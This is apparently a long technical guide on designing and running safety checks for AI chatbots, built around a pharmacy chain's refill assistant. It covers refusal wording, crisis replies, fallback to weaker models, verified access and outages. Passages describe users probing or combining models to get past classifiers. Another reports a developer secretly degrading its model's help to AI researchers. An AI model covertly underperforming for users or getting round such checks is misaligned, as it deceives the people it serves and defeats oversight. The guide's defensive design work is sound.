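Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared five ways of responding to a request. Each of their 480 US participants put eight prepared questions to a set of chatbots, playing someone with an innocent purpose for half of them and someone with a malicious purpose for the other half. Four of the replies were full answers, and the other four each used a different style of refusal. Participants then rated each reply on 7-point scales. Full answers scored about 5.5 for satisfaction, 2.3 for frustration and 5.4 for transparency, and the refusals changed those scores as follows:

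| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | +2.85 | −2.63 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | +2.31 | −1.10 |
| Refusal with an offer of related information | −2.74 | +2.27 | −1.77 |
| Partial answer | −1.41 | +1.11 | −0.94 |

A partial answer reduced satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Satisfaction was almost the same whether participants played an innocent or a malicious person.

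The pharmacy shouldn't copy the winning style exactly. The partial answers in the study were deliberately vague and never mentioned that they left anything out, yet participants rated them at least as transparent as refusals that gave a reason. A customer who mistakes a vague reply about medicines for a complete one could get hurt, so the pharmacy's replies should state what they omit. Doing so may make customers less satisfied. Participants liked the partial answers much more than the refusals that offered related information, which were open about declining. But those refusals also contained different information, so the study can't show how much of the gap came from the open refusal.

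Explaining a refusal helps less when refusals are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 US participants 18 general-knowledge questions with prepared answers. Each participant saw zero, two or four refusals. The refusals were for lack of knowledge, not safety, and the explained ones added a single clause, such as "as I found conflicting information". With two refusals, the clause raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a 5-point scale. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Better wording therefore can't make up for a check that fires too often.

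Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. If the pharmacy tuned its chatbot to maximise customer ratings, the chatbot could end up guessing about medicines. Ratings are safer for comparing two wordings of the same decision than for deciding whether the chatbot should answer.

### Safe completions

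In August 2025, OpenAI described a way to train the model itself to choose among these replies. Its earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the request suggested about the user's intent. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give an example of how fragile that was: the o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting a firework material from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

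*Safe completion* shifts the judgement from the user's intent to the model's answer. The model first learns from examples of three responses:

- a direct answer, when the request is harmless
- a general answer without usable detail, when the policy restricts the subject
- a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives, when no part of the request is safe

In the next stage, the model writes its own answers and learns from a score:

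reward = helpfulness × safety

The reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score, and both run from 0 to 1. Suppose the model answers the paracetamol question with a toxic amount and scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety (all figures here are invented). The reward is 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a general answer with emergency contacts might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as suggesting a safer alternative, so the model can get a good reward even when it has to decline. If a user states a clear intent to cause harm, though, OpenAI's policy is to refuse even general information.

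OpenAI tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. For a controlled comparison, it trained two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which rates a bare refusal lowest and a refusal with safety advice or alternatives higher.

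Human reviewers also compared the two models' answers to prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The reviewers did not use OpenAI's policy or its helpfulness scale, so their preference is better evidence that people find the safe-completion model's replies more useful.

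GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, was also 9 to 10 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use and malicious prompts. When it gave an unsafe answer to a biology prompt, the potential harm was moderate or high in 14.7% of cases, compared with 42.7% for o3. The models differ in many other ways, so the new training may not explain the whole improvement.

The pharmacy can't retrain its rented model, but it can describe the three responses in the model's instructions and use the output check to catch drafts that go too far. An input check that blocks too readily would stop the model from writing a careful answer, which is a good reason to flag the paracetamol question at 0.45 instead of blocking it. For requests that the chatbot must decline, *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that adds an explanation and constructive alternatives to the refusal.

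### How much to explain

Giving a reason for a refusal lets an honest customer correct the check's mistake. Suppose a customer writes, "I need a doctor's note for my mother's tablets, where do I send it?", and the check flags it as a request for a forgery. If the reply is only "I can't help with that", she has to guess what went wrong. She might try several rewordings, which would make her look like someone trying to get past the check. If the reply says that the chatbot can't write doctors' notes, she can explain that she already has one. Customers who know the reason can also make more specific complaints, which help staff find faulty rules.

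One argument for giving users less detail is that explanations help people who are testing the check. They learn only that an attempt failed if they get a plain refusal. With a score, they could also see whether each rewording came closer to passing, and a highlighted phrase would show them what to change. The UK AI Security Institute's testers had such details when they broke through GPT-5.6's safeguards, but nobody reported how long they would have needed otherwise, so it is unknown how much the details helped.

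The chain can largely satisfy both arguments by telling customers the rule and keeping the score, the threshold and any matched words in its logs. A message such as "We can't help make drugs from medicines" gives a determined person no new information. Staff should write one reason for each category in advance instead of showing customers a guard model's explanation, which may be wrong.

The wording should describe what the service can't do and avoid guessing at the customer's motives. For the suspected forgery, the chain could write:

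> I can't write or change a doctor's note. If you already have one, I can tell you where to send it. If you need more tablets, your surgery can send us a new prescription.

### Replying to someone in distress

A bare refusal can do harm even when the chatbot is right to withhold the information. Someone who has just mentioned suicide may take "I can't help with that" as a rejection, and a parent whose child has swallowed tablets loses time. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, direct refusals added 1.58 points to participants' ratings of how disturbed they felt, compared with 0.26 for partial answers. The participants were role-playing and asked about subjects such as classic jokes and balanced diets, so the figures don't measure how a person in crisis would react.

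A crisis reply should acknowledge what the person wrote, ask whether they have taken anything, and give an emergency number and a crisis line that is open at that moment in the customer's country. It should also explain what will happen next. It should leave out amounts, methods and any discussion of the chain's policies. If a customer writes, "I want to take the whole packet and never wake up", the chatbot could reply:

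> Thank you for telling us. Have you taken anything? If you have, or you think you might, call 999 now. You can also talk to Samaritans at any time on 116 123. I'm asking our pharmacist to join this chat, and they'll be able to read what you've written. Is anyone with you?

Little of the evidence shows which crisis wording works best. Neither refusal experiment studied people in crisis, and OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT are ratings of its replies and don't cover what users did afterwards. The chain should have clinicians write these messages, and staff should regularly test every phone number and button in them.

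### What the law requires

California and New York both require crisis protocols for *companion chatbots*, which sustain a human-like relationship with the user. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars operators from letting these chatbots engage with users without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the operator must show a notice that refers them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

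From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many of these notices they issued. The count will not show how many people in crisis the system missed, or whether anyone contacted the service.

In September 2026, California added Adam's Law, which keeps this protocol and introduces stricter duties towards users under 18 from July 2027. The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). According to *A Victory for Children*, a summary from Senator Steve Padilla's office, operators must notify a parent when a child is in imminent danger of self-harm. But the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires the operator either to notify a linked parent, unless that would risk serious harm to the child, or to give the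 child a direct connection to a crisis line. If the operator knows that a child has already seriously harmed themselves, it must notify a parent where practicable.

New York's rule requires reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and it requires a referral to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). According to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, the rule took effect on 5 November 2025 and carries a maximum civil penalty of $15,000 a day.

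A refill assistant probably falls outside these laws. California excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, and New York's law covers sustained, personalised conversations that simulate a human relationship. China's new rules also require crisis intervention but exclude customer service, according to Xinhua (2026). If the chain gave its assistant a friendly persona that remembered customers and chatted about their evenings, it would need to recheck the definitions. The chain needs a crisis protocol whether or not a law covers the assistant, because customers in crisis may write to it.

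### Passing the conversation to staff

A person's arrival can also upset a customer. A draft of China's rules required a person to take over when a user clearly brought up self-harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this logistically complicated and cites the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that someone suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make the problem worse. In its crisis reply, the pharmacy therefore tells the customer that a pharmacist will join and can read the chat.

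The pharmacist needs enough context to avoid asking the customer to repeat a painful message. For the customer who asked for sleeping tablets in the earlier example, the software could send this note with the full conversation:

> This user may be at risk of suicide. They asked for a refill of sleeping tablets, then wrote, "After tonight I won't be a burden to anyone." We showed them the emergency number and Samaritans' contact details at 21:14. We also asked whether they have taken anything, but they haven't answered yet. The refill is on hold. Their phone number and address are on the account.

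The note quotes the customer because a summary such as "seems low" could hide the urgency. It also records what the customer has already seen and which question is still unanswered, so the pharmacist knows where to start.

The chatbot can truthfully say it is asking the pharmacist to join, but it should wait until the pharmacist accepts the transfer before saying they have joined. If nobody accepts within, say, 60 seconds, the chatbot should tell the user, show the emergency number again and alert a second member of staff.

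Outside staffed hours, the crisis reply should drop the sentence about the pharmacist and keep the services that are open all night. The software should check whether a pharmacist is signed in, because a fixed timetable will be wrong when someone is ill. For less urgent questions, the chatbot can take a message and give a time for the reply, but it should never leave a possible overdose in a queue for the next day. A parent asking about a dose for a feverish baby at 3 a.m. can't wait until morning either, so the chatbot should direct them to a health line that is open, such as 111 in England.

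### Common faults in refusals

A common fault is sending the same prepared reply repeatedly. The check may keep flagging an innocent question as the customer rewords it, or it may fire each time because an earlier message is still in the conversation, as can happen with Claude. The chain should count how often each customer sees a prepared reply. After the second time, the chatbot should offer to connect the customer to a person or start a new conversation, and the software should carry any warning about self-harm into the new conversation.

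Another fault is refusing a whole message because of one part. If a customer writes, "Refill my inhaler, and write a note from Dr Hale for sixty more tablets", a check that gives the message a single label will block the refill too. The router can separate the two requests, open the refill form and decline only the note. It should not split a message that suggests a risk of suicide.

The most serious fault is telling a customer that a person will join the chat when nobody does, as Airbnb's older system could. The pharmacy can check for this by comparing the number of chats in which the chatbot promised a person with the number of those chats that a person joined. If the chatbot promises a pharmacist in 40 chats in a day and pharmacists join 31 of them (invented figures), staff need to find the other nine customers, starting with any whose messages suggested an overdose or self-harm.

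## Handing a blocked request to another model

When a safety check blocks a request to a powerful model, the chatbot often does not need to refuse, because a less capable model may be able to answer safely. Claude Fable 5 has worked this way since launch, and Anthropic argues that an answer from an older Claude model is a far better experience than a refusal.

### When a weaker model is safer

In August 2026, Anthropic explained why Claude Opus 5 can take biology questions that Fable 5's classifiers block, most of which come from students, patients and scientists. Fable 5 can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, so its help could be valuable to someone developing a weapon. Opus 5 is less capable in biology and can't help such a person as much.

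OpenAI used the same idea for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyberattacks.

The important quantity is *capability gain*, or how far the help takes someone beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can do. The term comes from a scale Anthropic has proposed for rating jailbreaks. If users can already choose Opus 5 from a menu, passing a blocked question to Opus 5 gives them no new capability.

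This argument fails when the request is harmful whichever model answers it. Any current language model can probably state a toxic amount of paracetamol or forge a doctor's note, so passing those requests to a weaker model would not make the pharmacy chain's chatbot safer. The chain should send its prepared replies instead.

Handing the request to a weaker model also fails when the danger is that the model will make a mistake. A weaker model is more likely to get an infant's dose wrong, so the pharmacy should pass that question to the pharmacist, who is more capable. Similarly, ChatGPT's router sent distressed users to a model that OpenAI considered better at such conversations.

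Even when the danger comes from a model's skill, the developer has to measure the gap between that model and its fallback separately for each subject. When safeguards interrupted Fable 5.1 during most of its September benchmark tests, Anthropic had Opus 4.8 complete the cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 complete the biology tasks. Anthropic didn't explain why it used different fallbacks, but Opus 5 has nearly the same cybersecurity safeguards as Fable 5, so it would probably have blocked many of the same requests. Measurements of the gap also go out of date whenever a newer model becomes the fallback.

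Finally, a user can combine the two models' work, as Trajectory Labs' testers did with Fable 5.1 and a weaker model. Testing each model alone would miss this.

### How Claude's fallback works

In Claude's own apps, the switch is automatic and the user sees a notice. Developers who build on Claude through its API (the interface through which their software calls the model) have to turn it on. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how it worked in late 2026:

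1. A classifier stops the request. The service creates a refusal, which has the status code for success and usually names a policy category.
2. If the developer has set the `fallbacks` option to "default", Anthropic's server looks up the model it recommends for that category. If there is no recommended model, the refusal stands.
3. The server runs the same request on the recommended model, which may also refuse.
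4. The developer's software receives one response, which names the model that produced it. A marker shows where one model took over from the other and why.

A June example of this marker included only the names of the two models. The marker now also includes the category, so developers can count fallbacks by category.

| Category | What the request might involve | Charged if stopped before any output? |
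|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Malware, or code that exploits a flaw | No |
| `bio` | Dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Building a competing AI model | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Writing the model's internal reasoning into the answer | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Other breaches of the usage policy | No |

Requests in the `reasoning_extraction` category have no recommended fallback, and Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt instead. The developer's own instructions may be causing the refusals. If the pharmacy's software told the model to fill in a field called "reasoning" before every reply, that instruction could trigger refusals even on questions about opening hours. Developers can still ask for a short explanation of the answer.

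Developers can also name up to three fallback models themselves, and the server tries them in order. This suits a company that has tested its product with a particular model. Developers must choose from a permitted list, which for Fable 5.1 contains Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*.

With a *client-side* retry, the developer's own software receives the refusal and sends the request to another model. Anthropic's programming libraries include a component that does this, and it works on cloud platforms where the server-side version isn't available. Client-side retry is the only option for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, and for batches, in which a developer submits many requests for later processing. With a batch, the developer has to collect the refused requests and submit them again.

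### Stopping before the first word or midway

If a classifier stops the request before the first model has written anything, the user sees only the second model's answer. They wait slightly longer because the failed attempt also takes time.

Stopping a streamed answer midway is more complicated, because the user has already read part of it. With server-side fallback, that text stays on the screen and the second model continues from where it ends. The second model receives the conversation and the unfinished text, but not the first model's private reasoning or its unfinished requests to use other software. In the finished answer, the marker sits between the two models' text.

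If the developer asked for the complete answer at once, the server discards the unfinished text, and the second model starts again without receiving it.

Continuing from the unfinished text is convenient but weakens the safety argument. If Fable 5.1 has worked out the hardest step by the time the classifier fires, Opus 4.8 can build on a step that it might not have found alone. Discarding the text avoids this problem. Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of the two methods' safety, so it's unclear how much the difference matters in practice.

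### One conversation over two turns

Suppose a programmer at the pharmacy chain uses an assistant built on Fable 5.1 with default fallback. She writes, "Check the compiled version of our refill app for security flaws." Fable 5.1's rules forbid this even for the user's own software.

The classifier stops the request before any text appears and labels it `cyber`. If Anthropic recommends Opus 4.8 for this category, the server runs the request on that model. The programmer reads its answer, which identifies two possible flaws. If the chain has built a notice into its software, she also sees that the model has changed.

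Ten minutes later, she writes, "Draft an email asking the team to fix these." The server sends this harmless request to Opus 4.8 without trying Fable 5.1 first, which is called sticky routing. For about an hour after a fallback, the server keeps the name of the model that answered and a *hash* of the conversation (a short code calculated from its text). It doesn't store the messages for this purpose. When a later request begins with the same conversation, the server recognises it from the hash and uses the same model.

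If she comes back after two hours, the record has probably expired and the server tries Fable 5.1 again. The flagged request is still in the history, so the classifier will probably flag it again and the conversation will return to Opus 4.8.

Sticky routing avoids the delay and expense of repeated refusals, but it also gives the programmer a weaker model for an ordinary email. She could get Fable 5.1 back by starting a new conversation and pasting in only what the email needs. Developers can't rely on the routing lasting the full hour, because Anthropic describes it as best-effort. Their software must handle cases where the server tries the original model sooner.

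### What a handover costs

The chain pays nothing for the refused attempt in the programmer's first turn, because Anthropic doesn't charge for `cyber` refusals that arrive before any output. If the category had been `bio` and her conversation contained 20,000 tokens, the chain would have paid 20 cents for the refused attempt, at Fable 5.1's normal input price of $10 per million tokens, plus the price of Opus's answer.

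*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) reports that refusals before any output were free in every category when Fable 5 launched. Anthropic later began charging for them in three categories to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. When refusals are free, someone can test thousands of wordings without paying. Anthropic chose the categories in which it measures few false positives, but a biologist whose harmless question triggers the check still pays for the refusal.

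If the stop comes midway, the developer pays for the input, the text already written and the second model's attempt, whatever the category.

Switching models also adds to the cost of a long conversation. Claude can keep its processing of earlier messages in a *prompt cache* so that it doesn't have to repeat the work, but one model can't use another's cache. According to Bricken and colleagues, writing text to the cache costs at least 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs 0.1 times that price. Moving a cached conversation of 100,000 tokens to a new model would therefore cost at least as much as 125,000 ordinary input tokens, while staying on the original model would cost as much as 10,000.

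Anthropic refunds the difference through a *fallback credit*, except after a refusal by Haiku 5.5. Server-side fallback and the library component claim the credit automatically. To claim it, a developer who writes the retry by hand has to return a code from the refusal within five minutes and leave the prompt unchanged.

### Where the handover fails

Error monitors miss classifier refusals because they count as successes, so Anthropic recommends recording every refusal and every fallback model's answer, and raising an alarm when the two counts differ. Sticky routing can hide unanswered requests by adding to the count of fallback answers. Suppose the pharmacy's software records 400 refusals in a day, and fallback models answer 370 of them. If those models also answer 200 later turns through sticky routing, the software records 570 fallback answers, and the comparison no longer shows that 30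 requests went unanswered. The comparison should include only fallback answers that followed a refusal in the same turn.

If the developer has reached the fallback model's *rate limit*, the maximum number of requests they may send it in a given time, the server doesn't retry the request. It returns the original refusal with the name of a model to try directly. The developer's software can wait and then try that model, or send a prepared reply.

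The chain can reduce this risk by reserving enough capacity for whole conversations. If 20 conversations a minute fall back and each sends four more messages within the hour, the fallback model has to handle about 100 requests a minute. A classifier update that causes more false positives would raise the load.

Only a classifier refusal triggers server-side fallback. If Fable 5.1 is overloaded, the developer's software gets an ordinary error and has to handle it separately.

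Another common failure is that part of the software sends requests without the fallback setting. The setting applies to a single request and can't be turned on for a whole account. The pharmacy's main chat window might include it while the "Try again" button, written by a different programmer, leaves it out. Users press that button when something has gone wrong, so it handles many of the requests that most need a fallback.

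*Subagents*, models that carry out parts of a larger task, need the setting too. Bricken and colleagues explain that when a subagent receives a refusal, it moves to the fallback model while the others stay on Fable 5. A single function that builds every request would make the setting harder to forget, and a test could confirm that each part of the software handles a simulated refusal.

### Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research

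All these handovers can be visible to the user. But when Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately hid one safeguard from users. If someone asked for help developing frontier language models (the most advanced ones), Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would reduce the quality of its help without telling them.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, reproduced the relevant passage of the system card in his newsletter, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The safeguard covered work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models. Anthropic listed three methods it might use:

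- changing the user's prompt
- adding *steering vectors*, numbers that push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction
- *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, which adjusts the model by training only a small number of parameters

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reproduces a passage in which Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been large. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, about 30% of the affected organisations' requests would have received weakened answers. The true share was probably lower if these organisations used Claude more than average.

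Anthropic said it restricted this work because it worried about speeding up AI development as a whole, and particularly about helping other companies build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. It said it was uncertain how severe these risks were. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it also wanted a technical barrier against the people most willing to break those terms.

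Anthropic explained the secrecy only after the backlash, in a statement that appears in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard by changing a request until the warning disappears, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could target requests more narrowly, so the company could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

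But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. A user who sees a notice can report a false alarm or try another model, but a researcher who unknowingly receives weakened code may blame their own idea when an experiment fails. Anthropic would therefore hear few complaints about false positives, even if there were many.

Goldman (2026) collected the objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Lambert called the hidden loss of access "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that the policy strengthened the case that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared that the restrictions would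 hold back AI research on diseases such as cancer.

Some of these objections concern the secrecy, and others would apply to any restriction. In his newsletter, Lambert accepted that Anthropic had the right to use visible cybersecurity and biology filters, but asked why it hadn't used a similar classifier for AI research. Howard's complaint about unequal power would remain even if every user saw a notice. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to stop others from using Fable 5 to develop frontier models, but that hiding the limits was a serious mistake.

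Anthropic ended the secrecy within two days of the launch. It apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API users would receive a reason for the refusal. The restriction itself stayed. Willison wrote that dropping it entirely would have been much better.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might experience more false positives while the company refined the classifiers, but gave no figure. By September, Anthropic counted `frontier_llm` among the categories with low volumes of false positives. That suggests the problem didn't become widespread, but the volume could also be low because few people do this kind of work, and the rate among AI researchers could still be high.

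OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page describes a milder gap in disclosure. When OpenAI began rerouting requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, it notified users only in an early test version of its command-line program, although API logs also showed which model had responded. OpenAI promised to add notices to its other programs within days. A company can avoid both problems by building the notice before it starts rerouting requests.

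### Lifting checks for verified professionals

Even a visible fallback doesn't help a professional who needs the stronger model's abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore relax some checks for people and organisations whose identity and work they have verified.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers of access and covers certain Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos, the version of Fable with looser safeguards. Anthropic aims to decide applications for the lowest tier, Defense Access, within two days. It aims to decide Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though high demand has caused delays. Each organisation can have up to 75 approved users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access.

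Verification creates a new risk, because a criminal who steals an approved account also gets its privileges. Organisations applying for Defense Access must already use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. The stricter tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls. Anthropic normally keeps data from the programme to look for misuse, but it exempts some organisations.

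Approval covers only cybersecurity, so a verified penetration tester still faces the usual biology checks. It also covers only an organisation's own work unless Anthropic separately approves a service for customers. Members may still be blocked by mistake when doing work that their tier allows.

A separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives researchers access to Mythos with safeguards designed for professional biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists both programmes as routes to the latest version.

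OpenAI has a similar arrangement. If its monitors moved a developer's account from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, the developer could regain access by verifying their identity. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reduced classifier refusals for approved defenders doing work such as malware analysis, but still blocked activities such as stealing passwords. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* adds that approval doesn't permit members to resell access or test systems without authorisation. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions, so an independent scientist with a legitimate project may be unable to get access.

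Anthropic also offers some of Mythos's abilities to users who can't give it instructions directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how a product can run the model in the background and return only a finished result. Claude Security, for example, uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs. The customer can't ask Mythos to write an attack, and a person must approve each repair. But a list of flaws would also help an attacker who had obtained someone else's code, so the design's safety depends partly on ensuring that customers scan only code they own.

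## Handling failures of the checks and keeping them current

A check is software, often running on another company's servers, so it sometimes crashes, runs too slowly or loses its connection. The pharmacy's assistant then has a message or a draft answer with no verdict. Unlike a block, a missing verdict is evidence only about the check, not about the text.

The software should distinguish three results: pass, flag and no answer. Suppose the code blocks a message only if the guard model's output contains the word "unsafe". If the guard model crashes and returns an empty reply, the message gets through unchecked. Letting messages through whenever the output contains "safe" would be worse, because "unsafe" contains "safe" and flagged messages would get through. The code should accept only an exact label and treat anything else as no answer.

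### Failing open and failing closed

When a check is unavailable, a system that *fails open* lets the traffic through unchecked, and one that *fails closed* stops it.

Google and Microsoft both document filters that fail open. Google's Model Armor screens the prompts and responses of Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform processes a request without screening if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or doesn't operate in that region. If the region lacks the developer's template (the saved settings for the screening), the request fails instead.

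Microsoft documents similar behaviour for the content filter on its Azure service. If the filter is down or too slow, the developer receives the unfiltered answer with HTTP status 200 and an error object containing the message "The contents are not filtered". A blocked prompt returns status 400, and a blocked answer has its `finish_reason` set to "content_filter". Software that reads only the status and the finish reason can't distinguish an unfiltered answer from one that passed the filter.

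A skipped check is harder to notice on Google's platform. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* notes that a normal answer doesn't prove the screening ran, and advises developers to turn on logging and count skipped checks separately from clean results. But logging doesn't stop an unchecked answer from reaching the customer. To fail closed, the pharmacy would have to call the check itself and hold the answer until the result arrives.

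A check can also be turned on and still let unsafe content through. Google's project-wide screening starts in a mode that inspects text but doesn't block it, and the developer needs a second command to turn on blocking. The screening also skips uploaded documents such as PDFs, so a pharmacy that accepts scanned prescriptions would have to send those to the check separately.

### How many messages an outage affects

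Suppose each of the pharmacy's checks is available 99.9% of the time. (All the pharmacy's figures in this section are invented.) Of 100,000 messages a day, about 100 reach a given check while it is down. They go unchecked if the system fails open and unanswered if it fails closed. With three checks in a row that fail independently, the number of messages affected by at least one failure is

(1 − 0.999³) × 100,000 ≈ 300

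If all three checks are set to fail closed, 300 customers a day get no normal answer. If all three are set to fail open, nearly all of those 300 messages still go through two working checks, and a message would skip all three about once in 27 years.

Checks often share servers and networks, which makes them more likely to fail together. Zhao and colleagues describe how Airbnb put the two models in its Dynamic Response assistant on shared capacity so that they are available or unavailable together. That makes sense when the assistant needs both models, but it would be a mistake for a check and its backup.

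The daily average can also be misleading because failures may come all at once. An availability of 99.9% allows almost nine hours of downtime a year, and a single outage of that length would affect about 36,500 messages.

At the pharmacy's base rate of 0.2%, the 100 messages a day that miss one check would include a harmful one about every five days. Failing closed would block that message but also turn away more than 99 harmless customers a day, which is a good argument for failing open on everyday questions. But these figures hold only if harmful messages are no more common during an outage, and someone who notices that a check is down may take advantage of it.

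### Time limits, retries and a backup

A check that takes too long is as useless as one that has crashed, so the software needs a time limit. In Dynamic Response, the final checks and the display of the answer took a median of 0.7 seconds, but about 2.3 seconds or more in the slowest 1% of turns. If the pharmacy set its limit at 2.3 seconds and its checks were equally slow, about 1,000 messages a day would time out, ten times the number affected by one check's outages. A longer limit would cause fewer timeouts but make every customer wait longer during a real outage.

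One retry after a short, random delay fixes most brief faults. The software should retry only when the check returns no verdict, never after it flags a message. If timeouts are independent, a retry cuts the 1,000 to about 10. In an outage, the retry also fails and doubles the load on a failing service. After perhaps five failures in a row, the software should therefore stop calling the check for half a minute, a technique called a *circuit breaker*.

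Meanwhile, a simpler check can take over, such as fixed patterns and a small classifier on the pharmacy's own servers. About 73 harmful messages a year would arrive while the main check was down, and without a backup all of them would get through. A backup that caught 60% would miss about 29, whereas the main check would have missed about 4. The pharmacy can also give the backup a low threshold, because the extra false positives would affect only about 100 messages a day. Since the backup rarely acts, it should score a sample of normal traffic so that staff notice if it breaks.

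### What the pharmacy does on each route

When the input check is down, the pharmacy chain doesn't know which risk category a message belongs to. If the router still works, the chain can use the customer's intent instead. The following plan applies when the backup has failed too.

| Route | If there is no verdict on the message | If there is no verdict on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | Fail open | Show the standard opening-hours page |
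| Facts about a product | Fail open if the output check works | Discard the draft and link to the leaflet |
| Refills | Open the form, but hold the order until a pharmacist has read the message | Show the form's standard confirmation |
| Medicine safety and possible overdoses | Show the emergency contacts and call the pharmacist | Discard the draft and do the same |
| Requests about doctors' notes | Fail closed, and explain how to get a prescription | Discard the draft and do the same |

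The refill rule is strict because a refill request can also contain a sign of suicide risk, as the request for sleeping tablets did, and only the risk check screens for such signs.

Failing closed should never leave the customer with a blank screen. If the router is down as well, the app can show a fixed menu with the emergency number, a button to contact the pharmacist and a link to the refill form, none of which needs a language model.

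### How Dynamic Response falls back

In Dynamic Response, the large model that chooses the route can take at most three steps per turn. If it exceeds that limit, makes an invalid tool request or receives contradictory information, the smaller model writes a conservative reply from the information already available. Airbnb's rules forbid this fallback from inventing actions or bypassing safety routing, so a customer whose message raises a safety concern should still reach a person.

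The software logs what triggered each fallback and separates infrastructure failures from policy failures. Infrastructure failures are timeouts and malformed tool results. Policy failures occur when no permitted action fits or the customer's situation is ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues separate the two because different people have to fix them. An engineer can repair a slow connection but can't decide what the assistant should offer a customer whose problem the rules don't cover.

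Staff would miss this distinction if they tracked only the total number of fallbacks. If the pharmacy had 100 fallbacks on Monday, mostly from timeouts, and 100 on Tuesday, mostly from questions about a newly recalled medicine, the total would look stable and staff would not notice the gap in the rules.

This kind of fallback still needs a working model to write the reply. During the migration, Airbnb also kept the previous system ready to take over.

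### What to log and how long to keep it

For each message, the pharmacy should log which checks ran, their scores and results, how long they took, and what the customer saw. It should also record the versions of the model, rules, classifier and thresholds. Otherwise, staff who investigate a complaint two weeks later may test the message against a newer check, see it pass, and mistakenly conclude that nothing went wrong.

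Keeping the text of conversations helps staff investigate failures but puts customers' privacy at risk. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, even for business customers and on other companies' platforms. It said it would use the data only for safety, log all human access and delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases. The records help it detect attacks spread over many requests and reduce false positives. If someone reports a bypass after six weeks, though, the original conversations will probably be gone.

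A pharmacy's chats contain health details, so the chain should check what the law allows before it decides how long to keep them. It could keep full conversations for 30 days, and scores and results without the text for a year, which would let it compare one hay fever season with the next. Staff could keep some reviewed messages longer as test cases after removing personal details. Deleting names may not be enough, since a rare illness mentioned together with a small town can identify someone.

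### Appeals

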